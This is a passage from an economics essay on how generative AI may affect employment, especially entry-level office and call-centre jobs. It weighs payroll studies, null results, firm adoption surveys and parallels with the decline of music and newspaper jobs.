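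Demand may not grow that much. *Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that there is a fixed "lump of calls to answer", and that a human charges $2 to $10 for a call that AI will handle for pennies. Fixed demand is plausible for refunds and forgotten passwords, since cheaper help doesn't make people forget their passwords more often. It is less convincing for services that companies now ration, such as phone support in less widely spoken languages.

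According to the essay, companies had not already automated these calls mainly because the technology was too limited, and some had dismissed call-centre staff and soon rehired them. Commonwealth Bank of Australia nearly did the same in 2025. In July it announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The bank said the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but the staff's union said calls were increasing and managers were offering overtime to cope. In August the bank apologised, said the jobs were not redundant after all, and let the workers keep them. A case involving 45 jobs is little evidence about the whole industry, and AI has improved since, but it shows why announced job cuts are poor evidence of lasting ones.

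High staff turnover also hides displacement. Global call-centre employment has fallen by about 2 percent a year since its peak. If 30 percent of agents leave each year, employers can cut staff at that pace without layoffs by leaving about one vacancy in 14 unfilled, which leaves fewer openings for newcomers.

### Young workers in US payroll data

Payroll figures published by SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, show that employment of the youngest US customer service representatives fell after ChatGPT's release, while employment of older ones held steady or grew.

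The figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the best-known study of AI and entry-level work, first released in August 2025. The latest version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for employers of more than 26 million US workers. The main sample follows the same employers every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time employees.

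The study divides occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed to AI, based on scores from earlier research. That research used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to judge which tasks such a model could speed up substantially. The scores measure what AI could do, not how much employers use it.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. This gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

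Older workers show no comparable gap, and the study finds no widespread loss of jobs. Employment across all ages grew by about 4 percent in the most exposed group, compared with 6 percent in the whole sample. Young workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large fall in their employment barely affects the total.

Some of the findings fit an AI explanation well. The study uses usage records from Anthropic's chatbot Claude to group occupations by whether people mostly hand it whole tasks or mostly use it as an aid. Young workers' employment fell in the first group but showed no clear pattern in the second. The declines were also steepest in states where people use Claude most, although those states may differ in other ways, such as having more technology companies.

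### Comparing workers within firms

The 19 percent gap could arise because young people in exposed occupations happen to work for companies that are doing badly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also compare occupations within the same company. The method is roughly

log employment = company-and-occupation-group effect + company-and-month effect + exposure effect

The first term accounts for lasting differences within a company, such as always employing more accountants than cleaners. The second removes any change that affects all of a company's young workers equally in a given month, such as a general hiring freeze. The third measures how employment in the more exposed groups has changed relative to the least exposed group in the same company.

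By June 2026, young workers' employment was about 7 percent lower in the group most exposed to AI and 10 percent lower in the second most exposed group than if it had kept pace with the least exposed group. If AI were the only cause, the most exposed group should have lost the most. The 7 percent estimate is not statistically significant in samples restricted to larger employers.

These estimates have also changed considerably between versions. The study originally emphasised the within-firm comparison, which gave a decline of 13 percent with data to July 2025 and 16 percent a few months later. The researchers then matched job titles to exposure scores more accurately and filled in missing occupations, and the within-firm results shrank even though the simple gap kept widening. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement*, their summary of the revision,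 that this raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused.

The within-firm comparison can also miss some of AI's effect. If AI leads an outsourcing company to hire fewer people for every kind of job, the company-and-month effect removes that decline from the estimate.

### Interest rates and timing

Much of the decline may have come too early for AI to be the main cause. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) note in *Looking for the Ladder* that almost half of it had happened by June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release. Freelance clients did cut back that quickly, but an employer usually has to choose software, test it and reorganise work before it needs fewer recruits.

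Iscenko and Curto Millet, who work for Google, blame higher interest rates for the decline in entry-level jobs. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) quotes them attributing the decline to "a classic macroeconomic shock". The Federal Reserve raised rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023. When borrowing becomes more expensive, companies often stop hiring before they lay anyone off.

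Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) concede part of the point about timing in their reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. In their within-firm comparison, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and they accept that other causes probably explain at least some of the earlier fall. AI is a more plausible cause of a decline that began in 2024 than of an earlier one, but the 2024 date comes from estimates that predate the revision that made the within-firm results smaller.

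They reject interest rates as the explanation, because the occupations most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity barely changes the estimated decline, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall. The adjustment is imperfect, though, because it relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020 and does not distinguish young workers from older ones.

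A Census Bureau study is a useful check because it uses government records from a much wider range of employers. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, estimates that interest rates explain at most a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment up to mid-2025, which totalled 12.4 percent for people aged 22 to 24. Hiring of young workers in exposed industries dropped abruptly around ChatGPT's release. Few employers could have adopted the technology by then, so the timing is weaker evidence that AI caused the drop than it appears. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cautions that, after adjustment, some of the trends Tucker found may have begun before ChatGPT.

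### The pandemic, education and remote work

Companies hired heavily after the pandemic, so the later fall could be a return to normal. In the payroll data, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, because lockdowns did less harm to office work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that this gain had disappeared by November 2022. The later decline took exposed occupations about 17 points below their pre-pandemic level, whereas a return to normal would have stopped at that level.

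This answers only part of the objection. A company that hired too many graduates in 2021 may still employ them, now in their late twenties, and so may need few new ones even if its number of workers aged 22 to 25 is normal. Technology companies are the most likely to have overhired, but excluding them reduces the estimated decline only from 19 to 17 percentage points.

Education makes more difference. Jobs exposed to AI usually require a degree, and the pandemic disrupted the schooling of recent graduates, so employers may have reasons unrelated to AI to hire fewer of them. The table gives estimates for people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed group of occupations, relative to those in the least exposed.

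| Adjustment | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points, not statistically significant |
| Comparison within firms | −7% |

Adjusting for education could remove some of AI's real effect from the estimate, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. The study therefore treats 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range. Exposed occupations that employ few graduates also lost young workers, so a problem specific to graduates can't explain all of the losses. Even so, the lower figures in the table seem a better guide to what AI may have done by mid-2026 than the headline figure of 19 percent.

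Researchers disagree about how much remote work explains the decline in junior hiring. Using data from Revelio Labs, Lambert and Schindler found that it explained most of the apparent link between AI exposure and the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to ADP's records and found instead that AI exposure explained the decline and remote work added little. Because the method was the same, the disagreement seems to come from the data.

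### How far the payroll results apply nationally

ADP's clients in the sample are larger than typical US employers and have more staff in occupations exposed to AI. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed group in the ADP data, but by only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The survey estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

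The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed occupations and ADP shows it growing slightly slower. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain part of the difference. The decline is therefore well supported for private office work, but the 19 percent figure probably overstates the decline among all young Americans in exposed occupations.

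### Studies that find little or no effect

In the most detailed study with a null result, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including customer support, accounting and software development, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. In the first version, from 2025, they found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. Workers who used chatbots saved only about 3 percent of their time.

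This study measures what happened to people who already had jobs, so it could miss a fall in hiring. Humlum and Vestergaard examined early-career employment in a 2026 paper and found that it had declined in Denmark too. The decline was not especially large at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots, though one would expect it to be if AI were the cause.

The Budget Lab at Yale regularly compares changes in US employment with measures of AI exposure and use. Its June 2026 assessment found no clear relationship between these measures and employment or unemployment, according to The Straits Times. Its October 2025 report found that the mix of US occupations had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did when the internet spread, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT.

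These results are compatible with a loss of entry-level jobs because the Budget Lab looks at workers of all ages, and the Stanford study also finds little change for workers overall. Other studies find gains, including work by Johnston and Makridis, cited by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, that links AI exposure to higher employment in some sectors.

Employment may also hold up because AI takes over tasks faster than jobs. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* gives the example of radiologists. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton expected deep learning to outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists, although more than 500 AI products for medical imaging are on the US market.

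### What a null result can rule out

A study can find no effect because there is none, or because its data are too imprecise to detect one. Meng and Chen (2026) calculate how much displacement is consistent with the US null results. Their paper, *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, was first released in March and revised in November.

They start with how much time AI saves. In surveys between late 2024 and mid-2026, US workers used generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours and reported saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. An hour of use therefore saved about 0.36 hours, or 22 minutes. As a benchmark, Meng and Chen suppose that employers turn all of this saved time into job cuts. They write the effect on an occupation as

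change in log employment = −q × share of working time spent using AI

so q is approximately the percentage fall in employment for each 1 percent of working time that people spend using AI. If employers convert all the saved time into fewer jobs, q is 0.36. If they convert none of it, q is zero.

Meng and Chen then re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison using the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. Between early 2022 and early 2026, employment in more exposed occupations grew by about 1.3 percent relative to less exposed ones. But the margin of error runs from a relative loss of about 5 percent, which corresponds to a q of 0.39, to a gain of nearly 8 percent.

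| Comparison | Highest q the data allow | q if all saved time becomes job cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab design | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Chandar design | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The second row is a re-estimate of an earlier study by Chandar, who also worked on the Stanford payroll study. In both rows, the data are consistent with a larger response than the benchmark. Even if employers had cut jobs to match every hour that workers reported saving, these comparisons could still have shown no significant effect. Those cuts would have eliminated about 2 percent of employment, or roughly 3 million US jobs, by mid-2026, before counting any jobs that AI created.

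However, the Budget Lab design nearly excludes the benchmark. With an adjustment for earlier trends, the highest value it allows is between 0.37 and 0.39. An earlier version of Meng and Chen's paper excluded the benchmark in one of these tests, but a more precise simulation did not. If the paper's assumptions hold, the data do rule out losses much larger than the reported time savings.

The calculation's most important assumption is that employment responds to AI use in the same way in every occupation. It also relies on surveys in which workers report their own AI use. If a chatbot answers a customer directly, no employee spends time using it, so the surveys may miss the kind of automation that most threatens call centres.

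The Danish evidence is more informative. Meng and Chen calculate that it is compatible with job losses of up to about a third of the time saved. This assumes that only young workers lost jobs and that everyone who used AI because their employer encouraged it saved the average amount of time. Their inputs imply that encouraging chatbot use lowered early-career employment at Danish workplaces by at most 4 to 5 percent. This gives some reason to doubt that AI has had a large effect on young workers, at least through chatbots that employees use themselves.

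### Missing hires

The US losses seem to come mainly from employers hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs. In the Stanford data, the rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen since 2022, and it has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Layoffs would have raised the rate in the most exposed occupations.

The November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US also attributes the shortfall it finds to reduced hiring. It puts the shortfall at 1.5 million white-collar jobs, about 4.5 percent of the 33.4 million that the earlier trend would have produced. Employment totals alone cannot confirm this explanation, since more layoffs could produce the same shortfall, but it fits the payroll evidence.

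Irwin and Brown also cite the report's figures on job advertisements. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021. The share hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This suggests a cause specific to those industries, though not necessarily AI.

Weak hiring is a wider problem. St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market, in which companies neither expand nor dismiss many people. This hurts new entrants most because they still need a first job. The Canadian research centre CSLS (2026) attributes more than 89 percent of the country's recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring. But that rise is concentrated among teenagers, few of whom work in the office jobs most exposed to AI, so much of it probably has a cause other than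 AI.

Layoff statistics omit almost all jobs cut through attrition. US law requires large employers to give notice of mass layoffs, but not of vacancies they decide not to fill. A graduate who has never had a job usually cannot claim unemployment benefits, so these lost openings do not appear in benefit claims either.

Hiring statistics are not much more useful, because employers normally hire so many people. The white-collar shortfall of 1.5 million, spread evenly over the three and a half years since April 2023, comes to about 36,000 jobs a month. US employers hired more than 5 million people a month in 2025. The missing hires would be less than 1 percent of that number, well within its ordinary fluctuations.

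The unemployment rate can also understate the loss, because people who fail to get an office job often take other work, such as a job in a shop, and so count as employed. The Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) finds that among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying industries.

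Attrition can shrink a workforce only as fast as people leave, and American workers now leave their jobs less often than in 2022. An employer that wants to cut staff quickly may therefore have to lay people off. A study of California unemployment claims, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in occupations exposed to AI.

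## Which features of the earlier transition apply to AI

The history of music and newspapers is a good guide to AI only where the conditions that set the earlier pace still hold, and many have changed. For example, newspaper publishers cut jobs because their advertisers had left, but most employers that now hire fewer young office workers still have their customers.

### Lost revenue and lost tasks

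Music and newspapers lost jobs mostly because revenue fell. In call centres and offices, AI should cut jobs mostly by substituting for workers, though few employers say it has changed their staffing yet. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Over the next three, the executives expected it to raise output by an average of 0.8 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent. If output grows while employment falls, the jobs are being lost to substitution. These are only expectations, from people who use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and employees expected AI to raise employment by 0.5 percent.

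AI can still destroy jobs by reducing an employer's revenue. AI summaries in search results take readers away from news sites. Outsourcing companies are vulnerable too. When a bank replaces an outside call centre with software, the bank saves money, but the call centre loses a client and has to cut staff because its revenue has fallen, as newspapers did.

Newspapers took years to lose their advertisers, but an employer that keeps its revenue can cut jobs as soon as the software works. A profitable employer can also choose to wait. Suppose a support company could spend $2 million to replace 32 of its 80 employees with software and save $1.6 million a year. It would recover the cost in 15 months. If its managers wait a year because they fear losing clients, the company gives up $1.6 million but stays in business. A newspaper that has just lost $4 million of its $10 million in revenue can't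 wait that long.

The earlier pattern therefore applies in part. It fits publishers and outsourcing companies now, and could extend to other employers if automated competitors undercut them and take their clients.

### Consumers and employers as adopters

Anyone with a computer and an internet connection could use Napster, and a landlord could post on Craigslist without permission. Clients of freelance writers can switch to AI almost as easily, which helps explain why advertisements for freelance writing fell within months. But most service work happens inside companies, where managers have to choose software, connect it to their records, decide who handles its mistakes and change employees' tasks.

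US businesses are adopting AI quickly. The share using it rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Census Bureau survey data charted in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026). In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026), Willison calculates that the share among businesses with at least 250 employees rose from about 30 percent in February to 40.7 percent in October. Later figures may not be comparable, because an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its questions in October. In May, 39.7 percent of businesses in the information sector used AI, compared with around 14 percent in retail, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* (2026).

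Other surveys give much higher figures. The Federal Reserve (2026) compares estimates from late 2025 that range from 18 percent of firms to 78 percent when firms are weighted by employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that weighting raises the bureau's figure only from 18 to 32 percent, so the rest of the gap must come from differences in the questions and in the firms that answered.

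Far fewer businesses have reorganised work around AI than have adopted it. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) summarises answers to extra questions that the Census Bureau asked between November 2025 and February 2026. Of the businesses using AI, 64 percent had changed nothing to use it, 15 percent had trained existing staff and 15 percent had built new workflows. Since 18 percent of businesses used AI, fewer than 3 percent of all businesses had built a new workflow. Only 2.3 percent reported that AI had increased their employment, and 2.0 percent that it had reduced it.

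About a tenth of the businesses using AI said it performed a task that an employee used to do. Of these businesses, the share saying AI had taken over "a large number" of tasks rose from 2.4 to 7.1 percent in two years. That is fast growth, but the 7.1 percent represents only about one in 700 US businesses.

The working paper suggests that reorganisation matters more for jobs than AI use alone. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues found that deploying AI across business functions and investing in operational changes were both associated with falling employment. After accounting for these, they found no such association for employees' use of AI in their own tasks. This is a correlation, and a company that already planned to shrink might invest in automation for that reason. Financial trouble is a less likely explanation, because businesses that used AI more broadly also tended to perform better.

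The speed of consumer adoption is a reasonable guide to how quickly AI will displace work in freelance markets. It is a weaker guide for employers, because most of those that use AI have not yet made the changes that seem to go with job cuts.

### Copying a song and copying a skill

File sharing copied finished recordings, so musicians were still needed to make new ones, and the number of US musicians grew while CD sales fell. AI systems learn to perform tasks, so they can also take over future work, such as answering next month's customer emails. Record companies could sue over copied songs, but copyright gives workers no claim when an AI system learns their skills.

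On the other hand, new work can contain new mistakes. A listener knows within seconds whether a file contains the right song, but a wrong answer to a customer can look like a right one, and the employer may have to pay for it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. These sums were small, but an error in reading a medical scan or preparing a tax return can cost far more than the labour that AI saved.

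Employers can reduce this risk by having people check the output, but checking takes time. Suppose an employee checks every result and redoes the failures from scratch. Let p be the share of tasks that AI completes correctly, and c the time it takes to check a task as a share of the time it takes to do it. The employee spends c on checking and, on average, 1 − p on redoing failures, so

share of working time saved = p − c

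An AI system that gets half its tasks right saves no time if checking its output takes half as long as doing the work. This calculation assumes that the checker catches every error and redoes each failed task from scratch. In practice, people miss some errors, but they can often repair a failed attempt instead of starting again.

Most jobs also include tasks that the software does not do. The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue that jobs are usually bundles of tasks that have to be done together, according to Chicago Booth Review. A radiologist finds abnormalities in a scan, compares them with the patient's history, decides how urgent they are, communicates the results and signs the report. Software that finds the abnormalities leaves the rest to the radiologist, including responsibility for the report.

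Automation has rarely eliminated whole occupations. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010 and attributes only one disappearance, that of elevator operators, largely to automation. Others, such as boarding-house keepers, disappeared mainly because demand for their services fell. However, occupations that survive can still lose many jobs. Newspapers still employ reporters, editors and advertising sellers, but far fewer than in 2000.

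The need to check AI's work may also affect which workers are harmed. Experienced workers are usually better at spotting errors, so an employer might keep them to supervise AI and stop recruiting juniors. That would fit the missing hires in US office work, although it is only one possible explanation.

The pattern from music and newspapers does not apply to AI. AI threatens future work as well as sales of existing work, but much of its output needs supervision, unlike a free song.

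### Technology that keeps improving

File sharing improved as broadband and CD burners spread, but it could only distribute copies. Craigslist took classified ads from newspapers but never produced local reporting. Generative AI, by contrast, keeps getting better at the tasks it already does and is taking on longer ones.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how the company's researchers use AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks. In March 2026, agents working without human help completed 23 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 46 percent. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded unaided 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but 25 percent of the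 time when writing code to run finished models.

Doubling an AI agent's success rate can far more than double the time it saves. If checking its work takes a sixth as long as doing the task, an agent that succeeds 23 percent of the time saves about 6 percent of a researcher's time, and one that succeeds 46 percent of the time saves about 29 percent. An employer who finds AI hardly worth using could therefore find it very useful within about six months, so employment data from 2023 or 2024 are weak evidence about how many jobs today's systems will replace.

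The figures in OpenAI's November report are an imperfect measure of capability, because its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. The Rundown AI noted that in OpenAI's September report on its agents, more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention, and the success charts excluded uncertain outcomes. OpenAI's researchers are also unusually skilled at using AI and spend heavily on it. In October the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. Few customer-service departments could justify that expense, whereas file sharing cost its users nothing.

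Tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also show rapid but uneven progress. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it. In 2025 it found that the length of task leading models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recently, it has doubled about every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to longer and more open-ended work. Models continued to improve exponentially at some tasks but were weaker where success depends on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Developers can train a model intensively on problems whose answers a computer can check,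 such as code and mathematics, but this is harder when nobody can quickly tell whether a decision was right.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that forecasts based on such tests greatly overstate what AI can do at work. At an 80 percent success rate, the task lengths implied by METR's measure are 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. These gaps are a good reason not to turn benchmark scores directly into forecasts of job loss. But OpenAI's figure was still growing, and employers respond to what AI can do for them, even if it falls far short of a forecast.

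Rapid improvement can also delay job cuts. A company that rebuilds its support department around this year's software may have to rebuild it again next year, so it can make sense to wait. But AI does not have a narrow, fixed use, as the earlier technologies did. In 2003 a forecaster could know that Craigslist threatened newspapers' classified advertising, but nobody can identify as reliably which work AI threatens.

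### Does cheaper output create more work?

Automation sometimes increases employment in the industry that adopts it. Bessen shows that US employment in cotton textiles, steel and car manufacturing grew for decades while output per worker rose quickly. In cotton, output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but cloth consumption rose a hundredfold, so employment more than tripled.

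His explanation is the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage rise in purchases for each 1 percent fall in price. If competition forces companies to pass on all their savings as lower prices, then for small changes

percentage change in employment ≈ (ε − 1) × percentage change in output per worker

A 10 percent rise in output per worker raises employment by about 10 percent if the price elasticity of demand (ε) is 2, and cuts it by about 5 percent if ε is 0.5. Demand for all three products was very elastic at first and barely elastic later.

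| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen calls these estimates very rough, but the pattern makes sense. When cloth was expensive, most people owned few clothes, and lower prices let them buy more and put up curtains. Once they had enough cloth, further price cuts increased sales very little. Production jobs in the main branch of US textiles then fell from more than 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, and in steel from more than 500,000 to 100,000, partly because of foreign competition. On average, jobs halved about every 12 years in textiles and every 23 years in steel. Textile jobs disappeared about as fast as newspaper jobs did after 2001.

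Cheaper music and advertising helped employment much less at the companies that had sold them. A Spotify subscriber pays the same to hear one song or a thousand, so extra listening adds no revenue. Free classifieds encouraged people to post more ads, but they posted them on a website with few employees.

The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over three years. If their firms passed on all the savings to customers, these figures would imply an elasticity of about 0.6, which is too low to prevent job losses. Firms that keep some of the savings as profit will cut prices less, so the true elasticity could be higher.

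The effect of lower prices on demand probably differs a great deal between services. Demand may be nearly fixed for routine customer support, but people might buy more legal advice or tutoring if it were cheaper. Bessen gives the example of software that searches legal documents for evidence. The number of paralegals rose as use of the software grew rapidly.

Elastic demand protects jobs only while people still do part of the work. If software handles a whole customer call, a company can answer twice as many calls without hiring anyone. Bessen limited his analysis to the following ten or twenty years partly because he expected AI to eventually replace people completely in more occupations. His account therefore applies mainly to services where demand can grow and people still do some of the work.

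### Job cuts in recessions

Newspapers made their deepest cuts in the 2008–09 recession, when advertising collapsed, and did not restore the jobs afterwards. Research on other occupations suggests that technology often displaces workers in such bursts. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu sorted US occupations by whether the work follows set routines, such as assembly or filing, and tracked the share of the population working in each group. They found that 88 percent of the decline in jobs vulnerable to automation between 1990 and 2017 occurred during recessions or in the months just before and after, according to NPR's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026). The three recessions lasted 34 months in total, about a tenth of the period, but the 88 percent also includes losses in the surrounding months.

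Companies under pressure have to find savings, and reorganising disrupts less when there are fewer orders to fill, so an employer that had put off replacing staff with software may then go ahead.

But the 88 percent figure alone doesn't show that technology caused the losses. If an occupation loses five jobs in every recession and regains three in every recovery, recessions account for 250 percent of its net decline, whatever the reason the other two jobs don't return. Christopher Foote and Richard Ryan found that mid-skill jobs had always been more sensitive to recessions, partly because many are in volatile industries such as construction and manufacturing. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels tested the theory using 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. In recent recoveries, employment did not return more slowly in industries with more routine work or more exposure to robots. This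 is a serious problem for the theory, because other rich countries were using much the same technology as the US.

Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn provide better evidence of a lasting change within the US. They compared job advertisements in cities that the 2008–09 recession hit hard with those in cities it hit less hard. Employers in the harder-hit cities raised their skill requirements more, and kept them higher until at least the end of 2015. The higher requirements outlasted the worst unemployment and were accompanied by more investment in equipment, which suggests that companies had reorganised, although at first employers may have been choosier because so many people were looking for work.

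Generative AI has not yet been through a general US recession, so nobody knows how employers will use it in one. AI could also help cause the next one. According to a J.P. Morgan analysis cited by NPR, 42 AI-related companies accounted for about two-thirds of the gains in the S&P 500 share index since early 2024. AI-related companies are also borrowing heavily to build data centres. If AI companies failed to earn enough to repay their debts, price competition between them could still leave other employers with cheap software just as those employers' sales were falling. However, a recession could also leave employers without the money to install it.

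The earlier pattern probably applies to AI. Profitable employers can currently take their time over replacing staff, but a recession would put many of them under the kind of financial pressure newspapers faced in 2008.

### Where displaced workers can go

Newspapers employed 459,000 people in 2000, a tiny part of the US workforce. Other media companies were shrinking too, but people who left newspapers could look for work in the rest of the economy, which the internet had not damaged in the same way. About 32 million people in the US now hold white-collar jobs, 70 times as many. If AI eliminated 5 percent of those jobs, 1.6 million people would need other work, more than three times the number newspapers employed in 2000. Many of them would apply for the same remaining office jobs.

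Counting jobs also misses changes in wages. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson argue that the effect of automation depends on whether it removes the easier or the harder parts of a job. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, leaving clerks with harder work that fewer people could do. Between 1980 and 2018, accounting clerks' wages rose 39 percent while their employment fell 32 percent. Inventory systems took over the more skilled parts of stock-keeping, so more people could do the remaining work. Employment of inventory clerks rose 175 percent, but their wages fell 13 percent.

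AI can have both effects within one occupation. Senior software engineers can hand over routine coding and spend more time on design, but routine coding is the skilled part of a junior engineer's job. Autor and Thompson's framework predicts lower pay for beginners but potentially more employment, because people with less technical training could enter the field. Payroll data show fewer young workers in occupations exposed to AI, so the extra jobs have not appeared yet. Employers may be giving the simpler work to AI instead of less qualified people.

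Autor and Thompson also warn that new kinds of work usually don't go to the people who lost the old work. Few of the factory workers displaced by automation became programmers. The new jobs may also come too slowly. They say the Industrial Revolution had raised productivity for five decades before working-class living standards began to improve.

The case that the labor market will keep absorbing displaced workers is that people have always been bad at imagining future jobs. About 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940. Autor and Thompson reject the idea that the amount of valuable expertise to learn is fixed. They are "highly confident" that most adults in 2030 will still have jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but less sure about 2040 and 2050. In *Automation and Jobs* (2019), Bessen similarly expects disruptive moves between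 industries more than mass unemployment.

The historical record is less comforting if displacement is fast. New specialties grew from nothing to 60 percent of employment over 78 years, an average gain of about 0.8 percentage points a year. In Levy Yeyati's model of a slow AI transition, displacement peaks at 2.6 percent of the workforce a year. New kinds of work have historically appeared much more slowly than that, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because displaced workers can also find jobs in older occupations.

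AI may also learn the new work. Earlier machines followed instructions that people had written, so new tasks usually went to humans first. Modern AI learns from examples, including examples of tasks that people can do but can't fully explain. In chess, teams of humans and computers briefly beat computers alone, until the computers became good enough to play without help. Autor and Thompson suggest that customer service may be going the same way. If so, a call-centre worker who retrains to supervise AI might need to retrain again a few years later.

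The ease of moving to other work therefore partly applies to AI. Workers can still move easily while AI reduces employment in only a few occupations, but they could not if many services shrank at the same time.

### The seven features compared

| Feature | Music and newspapers | AI | Verdict | Likely effect on the pace of job loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of job loss | Falling revenue | Often fewer workers for the same revenue | Applies in part | Cuts can start sooner, but profitable employers can delay them |
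| Who adopts | Consumers and advertisers | Mostly employers, who must reorganise work | Applies in part | Fast in freelance markets, slower inside companies |
| What is copied | Finished products | The performance of tasks | Does not apply | More work at risk, but checking and liability slow the cuts |
| Technology | Narrow, fixed use | Better results and longer tasks each year | Does not apply | Early data may understate later losses |
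| Demand | More use brought in little extra revenue | Varies by service | Applies in part | Slower where lower prices attract many new customers |
| Recessions | Deepest newspaper cuts in 2008–09 | Not yet tested | Probably applies | Sudden losses in the next recession |
| Breadth | Small industries in a growing economy | Could affect many services together | Applies in part | Displaced workers take longer to find new jobs if losses spread |

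## What the earlier pace implies for forecasts of AI job loss

The simplest forecast of job losses, which assumes that the recent pace will continue, can be far too low, as it would have been for newspapers. In January 2004, three years into their decline, newspapers employed 375,338 people, only 8.9 percent fewer than in January 2001, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is a loss of 3.0 percent a year. At that rate, they would have had 276,000 jobs in January 2014 and would not have fallen to half their 2001 employment until mid-2023. Instead, they had 205,736 jobs in January 2014, half the 2001 total. From 2004 to 2014 they lost 5.8 percent of their jobs a year, nearly twice the earlier pace.

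A forecaster could reasonably have left out 2001, because the US was in recession for much of that year, but the forecast would have been less accurate. The pace over the next two years was 1.9 percent a year, which put the halving around 2035.

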